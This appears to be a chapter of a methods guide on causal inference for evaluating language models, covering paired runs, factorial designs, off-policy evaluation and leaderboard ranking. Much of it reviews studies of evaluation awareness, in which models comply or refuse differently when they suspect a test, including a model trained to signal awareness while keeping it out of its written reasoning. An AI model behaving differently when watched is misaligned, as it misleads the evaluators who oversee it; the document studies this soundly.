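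Pairing also saves money, because fewer runs are needed for the same precision. Suppose the company uses its 2,000 runs to send 1,000 requests through both models. If the large model completes every request that the small one completes, the standard error drops from 1.9 points to 1.0. If the two outcomes are unrelated among requests of the same difficulty, it drops only to 1.7.

Randomisation still matters for whatever the reset does not cover. Companies update hosted models without notice, so an evaluator who runs one condition on Monday and the other on Friday may be comparing two different models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, shuffled his 12,800 requests before sending them and used a single provider for each model. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 answer a Bank of England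 household survey and shuffled the answer options for each simulated respondent, because models are sensitive to their order. A reset is also incomplete when the model has lasting memory, changes files with its tools or talks to a person. A later section covers trials with human users.

Pairing and coin-flip assignment both estimate the effect of the conditions only for the prompts in the set. If every prompt is a blatant request for a weapon, a model that always refuses such requests will show no effect, even if the conditions change how it responds to subtler ones.

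### Counting the right units

A model normally picks its words partly at random, so one run gives a single draw from what it might do. Suppose a test runs each of n prompts k times under both conditions. If the true effect varies across prompts with variance τ², and the difference between two single runs of a prompt has sampling variance ω², the estimated average effect has variance

(τ² + ω²/k)/n.

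In an invented example, the effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each outcome has close to a 50% chance of either result. Running 200 prompts once per condition gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Running each prompt ten times per condition lowers it to 2.1, and even unlimited repeats would leave it at 1.4. Running 2,000 different prompts once per condition takes the same number of runs as the ten repeats and gives a standard error of 1.6.

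The same problem can arise with far more responses. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 399 requests, each in English and five Indian languages and under five introductory notes. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, so one run per combination was enough. This produced 47,880 responses, 120 for each original request. If a request is oddly worded, all 120 of its responses may be odd, so Garg and colleagues grouped responses by request in their pooled regressions.

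Within a single model and language, they used McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose label changed between two conditions. Suppose 40 of 199 requests switch from compliance to refusal and 10 switch back (invented numbers). The test calculates how often 50 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 10. Four models and six languages make 24 such tests, and about one would look significant at the 5% level by luck, so they also corrected for multiple testing.

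The right way to group observations when calculating standard errors depends on the claim. Chupilkin wanted to draw conclusions about language models generally, so he clustered his standard errors by model, using the 20 models he tested. His standard error for the main effect is about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Treating all 12,800 judgments as independent would give roughly 0.3, which would understate the uncertainty about models he didn't test. He also points out that he chose the 20 models himself, so they are not a random sample.

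Evaluators also sample wordings, and often use only one. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much wording can matter for a measurement that many awareness studies use. Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and researchers score how well it separates other prompts of the two kinds. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and tested all 36 pairs with identical task text. On four sizes of one model family, changing only the framing for ordinary use moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. The reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.018 with one pair of framings. Unlimited extra test items would raise it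 to 0.021, and unlimited extra framings to 0.541. These figures come from small models and a measure of activations, but an evaluator who tests behaviour with one carefully written cue also risks a result that depends on its wording.

The evaluator should also choose the outcome measure before running the experiment. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) first used a language model to judge whether three other models carried out harmful requests, and found no significant change after their manipulation. Suspecting, among other problems, that the judge missed partial compliance, they wrote 150 new pairs of requests and counted a request as carried out if the answer contained a completed tool call. Some changes were large on this measure. The second measure is more objective, and they report both, but a researcher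 who tries a second measure after finding no effect on the first has two chances to find a striking result.

### Changing several things at once

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more changes. Chupilkin asked each model to play a national leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing it was to start a war. Five facts could each be low or high, giving 2⁵ = 32 scenarios: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each value of a fact occurs equally often with every combination of the others, so the effect of that fact is the difference between the average rating when it is high and the average when it is low.

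Crossing also reveals whether two changes reinforce each other, though the answer can depend on the arithmetic. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, tried two ways of making small models stop classifying a prompt as an evaluation. Rewriting the prompt changed the model's answer in 48.2% of cases, altering its activations in 27.0%, and both together in 70.5%. The combined figure is below the sum of the other two, 75.2%, yet above the 62% or so that two independent causes would produce. The changes therefore interfere with each other on one scale and help each other on the other. (The researchers call the outcome a "behavioral flip rate", but it records how the model labels a prompt, which says little about how it would act on one.)

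When many changes interact, the Shapley value is one way to divide their total effect among them. For each change, it averages how much that change adds to the effect over all the orders in which an experimenter could make the changes. Anesti and colleagues used it to find which price figures in a prompt moved GPT-3.5's estimates of inflation. Food prices had a heightened influence, as they do on people's estimates.

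### Natural and isolated effects of a text

Random assignment shows the effect of a change, but not which part of the change caused it. In an invented example, an evaluator collects 200 borderline requests. Half of them mention a test, and those also tend to be multiple-choice questions.

| Share refused (invented) | Free-form | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test | 50% of 20 | 70% of 80 |
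| Does not | 40% of 80 | 60% of 20 |

The model refuses 66% of the requests that mention a test and 44% of the others, a gap of 22 points. Within either format, the mention adds 10 points, and the multiple-choice format adds 20. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call the 22 points the natural effect of the mention, because the rest of the text varies as it does in real documents. The 10 points are the isolated effect, which requires the rest of the text to have the same distribution with and without the mention. Assigning whole texts at random to readers or models removes confounding from outside the text, but features within the text remain correlated, so the natural and isolated effects can still differ.

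An evaluator who wants to know how far a particular benchmark overstates safety needs the natural effect of all its features together. The isolated effect of the word "test" is useful for deciding whether deleting it would fix the problem.

The estimator that Lin and colleagues propose for the isolated effect combines reweighting with an outcome model. Each text is weighted by one over the probability that a text with its other features would have the same mention status. A multiple-choice request that mentions a test gets 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a free-form one gets 1/0.2 = 5. After weighting, both formats count equally among texts with the mention and among those without it, and the refusal rates become 60% and 50%. The outcome model predicts the refusal rate for every text with and without the mention. The full estimator takes the effect this model predicts and adds the weighted average of the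 model's errors, with the sign reversed for texts without the mention.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because its estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right. Suppose the weights are right but the outcome model ignores format, predicting 66% for every request with the mention and 44% for every request without it. Its predicted effect is 22 points. Its weighted errors average −6 points among requests with the mention and +6 among those without, so the correction is −12 points and the estimate is 10, which is right. If instead the outcome model were right and the weights wrong, the model's errors would average zero in every cell of the table, so the weights wouldn't affect the estimate.

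In real text, "everything else" doesn't fit in one column. An analyst has to summarise it, for example with the numerical representation a language model gives a document, and whatever the summary leaves out can cause omitted-variable bias. Lin and colleagues put a bound on it:

(bias)² ≤ σ²ν²C_Y²C_D².

σ² is the average squared error of the outcome model, and ν² is the average squared weight. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D to reflect how much the missing features could add to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights, respectively. A richer summary lowers σ², but it may also predict almost perfectly which texts have the mention, which makes some weights very large. The bias could cancel the effect only if the product C_Y·C_D is at least as large as the absolute effect divided by σν. In the invented example, this threshold is about 0.08. If multiple-choice format coincided with the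 mention 98% of the time, some weights would be 50 and the threshold would drop to 0.03. Lin and colleagues found that the estimator could recover the true effects on data where they knew them.

Researchers who write the prompts can avoid much of this by varying the features independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did so for a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. Standard probes are trained to distinguish benchmark questions from user chats, which differ in both context and format. A probe trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B labelled 94.5% of user requests as evaluations after another model had rewritten them in benchmark format. When the training data included all four combinations of context and format, the figure was 7.2%. The second probe may still have learned other quirks of its sources, since all the conversational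 "evaluation" prompts came from one dialogue dataset.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could make behaviour differ between test and deployment even if the requests were identical. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes a model's capability to tell test from deployment from its propensity to act on the difference, and measures only the capability. Predicting behaviour requires measuring the propensity, and the simplest experiment is to state in some copies of a prompt, but not in others, that the model is being tested.

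Garg and colleagues did this with four notes, comparing each with no note. Another model, which was not given the notes, classified each response as a refusal or not. The table gives the average change in the refusal rate across the four models and six languages.

| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| A formal safety evaluation with a red-team score | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |
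| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit note made models refuse more harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was significant in 23. Refusal rates rose by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. In Telugu and Kannada, one model already refused more than 91% of harmful requests without a note, so its refusal rate could not rise much further.

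The most informative comparison is between the two notes about logging. Both mention monitoring and neither contains the word "test", but refusal was 4.6 points higher (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7) with the note that mentions the safety team. This rules out models reacting only to being watched. It does not quite isolate the effect of evaluation, because that note also mentions that the team checks compliance with usage policies, and a reminder of the rules might itself increase refusal. Another note, stating that the usual policies apply but not mentioning review, would help separate the two effects.

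Chupilkin used a blunter cue, the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". It lowered average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, but a model could learn from the sentence both that it was being tested and what a good answer would reflect. Chupilkin says his design cannot separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". Some of the 13.4-point drop may therefore be ordinary instruction-following.

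His factorial design shows how the cue changed the influence of each fact. Without the cue, the probability of success was the most influential fact for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian victims were the most influential for 12. This shift seems to reflect less weight on other facts rather than more concern for civilians. After adjustment for the narrower range of scores, the weight on civilian victims hardly changed (from 0.81 to 0.88 standard deviations), while the weight on success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 and the weight on domestic support halved. An evaluator who saw only the lower average score would have a poor basis for predicting how the models would answer in a new scenario.

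A cue that a model is being tested can also be implicit. In the tool-call experiment, Abdelnabi and Salem asked models to forge documents for a real institution, such as Stanford University, or an obviously fake one, such as "Test University". One model, QwQ-32B, carried out 36.2% of the requests that named a real institution and 69.7% of those that named a fake one. The paired requests differ only in the name, but the name changes at least two things. A fake name can suggest a test, but a forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist also harms nobody, so a model could be more willing to write one even if it didn't suspect a test.

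All these designs identify the effect of the words in the cue. The effect of the model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to identify, because some models recognise a test without a cue and others ignore the cue. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) made this awareness partly visible. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a section sign in its answer whenever it thought a prompt was an evaluation, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. A small study at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a similar signal in models trained to write a particular kind of code annotation under evaluation.

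When the system prompt only reminded the model of its habit, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The share rose to 94.3% when the prompt also called the interaction an evaluation. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU knowledge test, the share was already 99.7% without that announcement, so it could hardly rise. In a set of simulated office scenarios, the announcement raised it only from 0.2% to 0.4%. To the extent that the sign tracks recognition, the announcement greatly increased recognition on HarmBench and barely changed it in the other two settings. A small effect of a cue on behaviour could therefore mean that awareness doesn't matter or that the cue didn't change awareness. A randomly assigned cue can serve as an instrument for awareness, under conditions that a later section examines.

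Removing cues raises the same difficulty as adding them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that deleting metacognitive instructions (those about the model's own thinking) from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models. Those instructions could well affect behaviour in other ways, so a change in behaviour after deleting them may not be due to the loss of awareness alone.

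### Editing activations instead of prompts

Steering changes the model's internal state and leaves the prompt unchanged. Abdelnabi and Salem collected passages from three reasoning models, some that raised the possibility of being tested and others that dealt only with the task. They trained a linear probe to tell the two apart, found the 800 rows of the models' weight matrices that best matched the probe's direction, and added or subtracted that direction. On Abdelnabi and Salem's own prompts, this raised the share of QwQ-32B's responses with stated awareness from 17.7% to 57.9% or lowered it to 0.8%. The effects on the forgery requests were less consistent.

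| Harmful requests carried out | Unmodified | Towards awareness | Away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, real name | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B, fake name | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, real name | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, fake name | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, real name | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B, fake name | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

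More awareness went with more harmful compliance here, whereas an announced safety test produced more refusals. The studies used different models and tasks, but a more likely reason for the disagreement is that steering QwQ towards awareness also raised the share of responses that treated the scenario as hypothetical, from 32.0% to 71.2%. Treating a scenario as hypothetical could make a model more likely to comply, even if recognising a safety test would make it more likely to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem describe the two ideas as entangled.

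Steering Qwen3 towards awareness of being tested raised its compliance slightly, and steering it away raised compliance sharply, which would be odd if steering changed only that awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that unspoken awareness of a test had made the unmodified model comply less. It's also possible that the edit weakened its refusals in some other way, especially since Abdelnabi and Salem allowed much larger edits away from awareness (up to 0.35 in their units) than towards it (less than 0.07). Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much of the change any disturbance produces.

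Noël's results give another reason for caution about what steering manipulates, because the treatment depends heavily on the framing used to compute the steering direction. Two directions computed from different items with the same framing were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variation in direction was common to all the framings.

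Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair written as if from a real user and the other as if from an AI evaluator. Steering the models along this direction raised their stated awareness by between 0.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. The experiment measured only what the models wrote about being tested, so the result is not evidence about their conduct. At some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses, which the researchers left out of the averages. Leaving them out is reasonable for mapping where steering works, but it would be risky when estimating the effect on harmful behaviour, because the evaluator would be discarding outcomes that the treatment had caused.

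The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a result with clearer consequences for behaviour, from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. The speaker says this is what we would expect if awareness of being tested had been causing the good behaviour. That may be right, but the feature could also help the model recognise requests it should refuse, in which case suppressing it would make the model behave worse in deployment too.

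### Stated awareness and refusals

The easiest evidence to gather comes from reading what models write. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, the interpretability company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute used a language model to search written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that 3 to 6% of responses contained such a remark, and that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among those responses.

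A gap like this can appear even when awareness has no effect. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to blatantly harmful prompts and 1,000 to subtly harmful ones. It refuses 95% of the blatant prompts and 50% of the subtle ones, whether or not it mentions a test. It mentions a test in 100 of the blatant cases and 10 of the subtle ones. The model then refuses in 91% of the responses that mention a test and 71% of the rest, a gap of nearly 20 points. These numbers are invented, but Bharadwaj and Kirk warn about the same mechanism, in which prompts that look like tests are often prompts that any version of the model would refuse.

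Even if the entire 18-point gap were causal, remarks in 6% of responses could raise the overall refusal rate by at most about 1.1 points. A large inflation of measured safety would have to come from awareness that the models do not write down.

Models probably do sometimes recognise an evaluation without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests in which the AI Security Institute asked two Claude models afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation. Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%, yet the share of interactions in which the model spontaneously mentioned a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Sorting responses by whether the model mentioned a test would therefore put many of Opus 4.6's aware responses in the "unaware" group, which tends to hide any real effect. Reading activations has not solved this problem. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues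 found correlations below 0.19 between the internal signal and the written remarks, and no probe or other interpretability method that Donnelly and colleagues tried could reliably predict the section sign. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that different measures of awareness mostly do not correlate across 37 open models.

Bharadwaj and Kirk took a better approach to the correlation by comparing responses to the same question. They used OLMo 3, whose developer, Ai2, publishes checkpoints from throughout training. OLMo 3.1 Think is the same model after 21 more days of reinforcement learning on the same dataset, and the Goodfire study had found nearly twice as many remarks about testing in it as in the earlier version. Using 444 safety prompts and eight responses to each, Bharadwaj and Kirk found that the rate of such remarks rose by about half during reinforcement learning.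 The rate had also been high during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned from responses written by another model. In a sample of safety prompts, 21% of those responses mentioned a test.

The two versions share the same base model and data, among other things, so the extra training is a credible cause of the extra remarks. But this was a single training run, and nobody knows how much the rate of remarks would differ if Ai2 repeated it with another random seed. The same 21 days of training also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning, so a difference in refusals between OLMo 3 and 3.1 would not measure the effect of awareness. Among responses to the same question, the gap in refusals between those with and without a remark seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

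Comparing responses to the same question removes the differences between prompts, but not those between responses. A response that happens to start by discussing the danger of a request may be more likely both to mention a test and to refuse, with neither causing the other. To find out whether mentioning a test affects refusal, an experimenter has to insert or delete the remark. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which doing so changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open models' answers.

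*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) shows that a correlation can mislead about the direction of an effect. Among responses that mentioned a test, those that described it as a test of capabilities complied with the request 32.1 points more often than those that described it as a safety test. The researchers then inserted sentences of both kinds into responses that had mentioned neither. Four of the five sentences about capabilities reduced compliance, by 2.3 to 10.0 points, and all six about safety increased it, by 1.4 to 12.9 points. These effects are mostly the opposite of what the correlation would suggest, though a model may react differently to an inserted sentence than to one that follows from its own reasoning.

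## Using the randomness already present in deployment logs

Many deployed systems already make some of their choices at random, so an evaluator doesn't always need a new experiment. The router in the running example randomly sends hard requests to the large model with probability 0.9 and easy ones with probability 0.1, and nothing else about a request affects the choice. If the company recorded those probabilities, an evaluator can use the old logs to estimate how a different routing policy would have performed. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation.

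### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

Write p(a | x) for the probability that the logging router gave model a to a request with features x, and q(a | x) for the same probability under the policy the evaluator wants to assess. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new policy's completion rate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ [q(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] · Yᵢ.

For a policy that sends everything to the large model, q is 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one. Requests that went to the small model therefore drop out of the sum, and each of the others is weighted by 1/p. The table shows this calculation for both models, using the 2,000 invented requests.

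| Requests (invented) | Completed | Propensity | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, easy | 95 | 0.1 | 10 | 950 |
| Large model, hard | 630 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 700 |
| Small model, easy | 810 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 900 |
| Small model, hard | 50 | 0.1 | 10 | 500 |

The weighted completions total 1,650 out of 2,000 (82.5%) for the large model and 1,400 out of 2,000 (70%) for the small model. The estimated effect is +12.5 points, whereas the raw comparison gave −13.5. Each hard request that went to the small model has a weight of 10 because nine similar requests went to the large model for every one that went to the small model.

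The method works because a request with probability p of reaching model a contributes Y(a)/p if it reaches that model and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is Y(a) whatever the request is like. The evaluator needs to know each request's propensity, p, but not its difficulty. This is an advantage when requests are free text, because Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether a prompt and its logged context contain enough information to remove confounding.

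The company can use the same logs to evaluate other policies. Suppose it considers sending every hard request to the large model and every easy one to the small model. The estimate for this policy is (700 + 900)/2,000 = 80%, compared with the existing router's 79.25%.

The estimate becomes less precise as the new policy departs further from the old one. With 2,000 requests, the standard error of the 12.5-point effect is about 6.4 points, compared with 1.9 for a coin-flip experiment of the same size. Much of the difference comes from chance variation in the number of rare cases. The example has exactly 100 easy requests at the large model, each with a weight of 10, but another batch might have 90 or 110. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which statisticians call self-normalisation, removes most of this noise and lowers the standard error to about 3.1 points.

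With many possible actions, even uniform randomisation can be wasteful. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) simulates a target policy that chooses among the ten best actions. In small samples, uniform logs often gave estimates close to 0 or 1 because the target policy would take so few of the logged actions.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Another approach, which computer scientists call the direct method, is to fit a model that predicts the outcome of each request under each option, then average its predictions for the new policy. Its estimates have low variance, but the model learns mostly from the pairings of request and option that the old router chose often, and may predict badly for the pairings the new policy would choose.

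The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches, as in the previous section's example of requests that mention a test. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, write it for logged decisions as

V̂ = (1/n) Σ { m(Xᵢ, q) + [q(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / p̂(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)] · (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) }.

Here m(x, a) is the predicted outcome, m(x, q) is its average over the new policy's choices, and p̂ is the propensity the analyst uses, which may be wrong. The first term is the direct method. The second term weights the prediction errors on logged requests to represent all requests.

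As in the earlier example, the estimate is correct even if one of its two parts is wrong. If the outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts 72.5% for every request at the large model, weighting its errors correctly adds 10 points, which gives 82.5%. If the predictions are right, their errors average zero for both kinds of request, so the estimate is 82.5% even if the analyst wrongly believes every propensity was 0.5.

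If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 72.5%. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is the average, over the new policy's choices, of

(1 − p/p̂) · (m − true expected outcome).

Errors in the propensities and in the outcome model's predictions multiply, so small errors in both cause little bias. If the propensities are within 10% of the truth and the predictions are off by 5 points on average, the bias is at most half a point. If the propensities are logged correctly, their error is zero, so the outcome model affects only the precision of the estimate. In the routing example, a correct outcome model lowers the standard error to 2.9 points.

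To test the method, Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets and hid the outcome of every option except one picked uniformly at random. The full data gave them the true answer for comparison. Over 500 repetitions, the inverse-propensity and doubly robust estimates were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method with a linear model had a much larger bias. Uniform random choice and exact propensities make estimation easier than it is with most production logs. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the doubly robust construction to preferences between answers, using a preference model for the predictions.

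### When the router leaves nothing to chance

Suppose the router had sent every hard request to the large model and every easy one to the small model. The formula for the all-large policy would then give 700/2,000 = 35%, because the sum has no entries for easy requests at the large model. Self-normalising would give 70%. The true figure is 82.5%, and the logs alone are consistent with anything from 35% to 85%. The doubly robust estimator would not fix this, because its outcome model would have to extrapolate to easy requests at the large model, with no logged outcomes to correct its errors there. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of ranking systems for advertisements, derives an error bound with a separate term for cases that a new policy would produce but the logs don't cover, and more logged data does not shrink that term.

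Overlap can also be so weak that a few requests dominate the estimate. Analysts often cap the weights, which reduces variance but introduces bias. In the routing example, a cap of 5 would lower the large model's estimate from 82.5% to 58.8%. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of the weights, so it probably added little bias. The propensities in that study were estimates from a model of the coach's past choices, so the results again depend on the assumption that the recorded features capture everything that influenced those choices.

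A better remedy is to build in some randomness beforehand. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a router that follows its scores with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among K options, so every propensity is at least ε/K. With two models and ε = 0.1, every request has at least a 5% chance of reaching each model, and no weight exceeds 20. Adding this randomness to the invented company's deterministic router would lower the completion rate from 80% to about 79.6%. That seems a small loss in exchange for being able to evaluate any other routing rule, unless a failed request could do serious harm.

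Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, show that even a deterministic rule contains some usable variation. If an algorithm decides only from recorded inputs, then among cases with the same inputs its decision is unrelated to anything else about them. They define an approximate propensity score as the average probability of a positive decision in a shrinking neighbourhood around a case. The data identify the effect of the decision where this score lies strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a router might give each request a difficulty score and send those at 60 or above to the large model. The approximate propensity is 0 below 60, 1 above it and 0.5 at exactly 60, so the logs identify the effect only for borderline requests. If the router also randomises a small slice of traffic, the logs identify effects throughout that slice.

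To compute the score for a complicated rule, the analyst reruns the rule many times on slightly altered inputs and averages the decisions. Narita and Yata applied this to American COVID-19 relief funding, which a fixed rule allocated to hospitals according to their characteristics. An ordinary regression suggested that each extra million dollars let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. When they used the rule as an instrument and controlled for the approximate propensity score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, and they concluded that the money had little or no effect.

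When a router processes text, its inputs may be hundreds of numbers representing a prompt. Changing those numbers slightly may produce a set that doesn't correspond to any prompt a person would write, which makes it hard to judge whether neighbouring requests are alike.

### Logging the answer a user did not see

An evaluator may also want to know the effect of a feature of the answer, such as its tone. Propensities for whole answers are little use for this, because any exact text has a tiny probability and a language model may never write it twice. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, avoid the problem by comparing each answer with one alternative. In their running example, a language model writes pitches for loans on a lending platform, and each respondent decides whether to approve a loan. They want to know whether concrete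 pitches lead to more approvals than plain ones.

1. The system prepares two pitches for each respondent. The pair can depend on anything, including traits of the respondent that nobody recorded.
2. It chooses one of the two at random and shows it.
3. The log stores the respondent's decision, the features of both pitches, and the probability of showing one pitch relative to the other.
4. The analyst drops every pair in which both pitches are concrete or both are plain.
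5. Among the remaining respondents, the analyst subtracts the approval rate of those who saw the plain pitch from the rate of those who saw the concrete one.

Athey and colleagues call each pair a "micro experiment" and the resulting data "logged counterfactual exposures". Suppose half of 4,000 respondents are generous and approve 60% of loans with a plain pitch and 65% with a concrete one. The other half approve 20% and 25%, respectively. The language model mostly writes concrete pitches for generous people and plain ones for the rest.

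| Loans approved (invented) | Saw a concrete pitch | Saw a plain pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Both pitches concrete | 910 of 1,400 (65%) | none |
| Both pitches plain | none | 280 of 1,400 (20%) |
| One of each | 270 of 600 (45%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| All respondents | 1,180 of 2,000 (59%) | 520 of 2,000 (26%) |

The raw gap is 33 points, but the mixed pairs give the true effect of 5 points without the analyst having to know who is generous. Averaging in the matching pairs as zeros would dilute the estimate to 1.5 points.

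The log also allows a simple check for selection. Among people who saw a concrete pitch, approval was 65% if the unseen pitch was concrete too and 45% if it was plain. The unseen pitch can't have changed anyone's mind, so the 20-point gap must come from differences between the respondents.

#### What the estimate means

The estimand is an average over respondents and the pairs the deployed system produces for them, which Athey and colleagues call a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect. It includes the effect of whatever else tends to accompany concreteness. If concreteness itself adds 2 points, a personal story adds 6, and concrete pitches contain a story 50 percentage points more often than their plain alternatives, the estimate is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 points. The estimand therefore resembles the natural effect of a text feature rather than the isolated effect, but without the confounding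 from who received which text.

Athey and colleagues argue that this is the relevant quantity for a platform deciding whether to steer its system towards a feature. It is exactly the right quantity if the platform would always show the more concrete pitch of each existing pair. In the example, doing so would raise approval among people with mixed pairs by 2.5 points, since half of them already see the more concrete pitch. Rewriting the system prompt to ask for concreteness is a bigger change, because it would produce new pitches and also affect the 2,800 people whose pairs currently match.

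#### Unequal chances and replays

If the system favours one pitch, the analyst weights each outcome by one over the probability that the system would show the pitch it did rather than the other. (The paper's formula for unequal probabilities gives the wrong weight for the plain side, but its later formula for replays is right.) The weights have to match the way the pair arose. Athey and colleagues suggest that a developer could request two answers from a language model and normalise their probabilities. This works if the system first fixes two candidates and then chooses between them in proportion to those probabilities, but not if it draws two independent answers and shows the first. Suppose a model gives answer B with probability 0.8 and answer C with probability 0.2. It draws B then C with probability 0.16 and C then B with the same probability, so both answers need the same weight.

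When nobody logged the probabilities, the developer may be able to rerun the system on the same prompt until the kind of answer the user saw has come up r times. If this takes T runs, T/r is an unbiased estimate of the weight. Fixing the number of runs in advance and inverting the observed frequency would overstate the weight on average. For a kind of answer with probability 0.2 and r = 5, the process takes 25 runs on average, and the estimated weight has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Athey and colleagues exclude prompts that almost always produce the same kind of answer, because they can take many runs to replay and provide little information about the effect.

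Replays are valid only if the model version, prompt and sampling temperature match those in the original interaction. Researchers can test this by comparing the replays with the original answers. Among prompts where 30% of the replays are concrete, about 30% of the original answers should also be concrete.

So far the support for the method is mathematical. Athey and colleagues work out what each estimator converges to in a linear model of the lending platform. A regression on the shown pitch alone mixes the pitch's effect with that of the respondents' preferences, and one that controls for recorded preferences is still biased if the system also responds to an unrecorded trait. The within-pair estimate avoids both errors. Athey and colleagues report no application to real data, so it isn't yet clear how many pairs in a typical chatbot log would differ on a useful feature.

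#### Comparing two models from single ratings

Athey and colleagues also propose a way to compare two language models without asking anyone to read two answers. Both models answer each prompt, the platform shows one answer at random, and the user rates it. If the feature being studied is which model wrote the answer, the two answers in every pair differ in that feature, and the estimate is the difference between the models' average ratings. This is an ordinary randomised experiment, and it would work even if the platform generated only the answer it shows. The unseen answer helps when the evaluator wants to explain the gap, for example by checking whether the longer of the two answers tends to get a better rating.

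The proposal is most attractive for long answers and conversations, where reading two side by side is impractical. A disadvantage is that some people rate more strictly than others. A side-by-side vote cancels out this difference, but single ratings need more users to average it out.

### Votes, rankings and missing ratings

Public leaderboards usually ask people to choose between two answers. They often convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their scores. They also use earlier votes to choose which models to compare, for instance by testing new models more often.

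Comparing some pairs more often than others can change the ranking even with unlimited votes. Suppose B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each 70% of the time. No set of scores fits this cycle, and if the platform compares all three pairs equally often, the scores tie. If it compares D with B less often than the other two pairs, the fitted ranking is B, C, D. If it compares B with C less often instead, the ranking is C, D, B. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* by weighting each vote by one over the probability that the platform would choose that pair at that moment. The weighted data then estimates the ranking that would result if all pairs were compared equally often.

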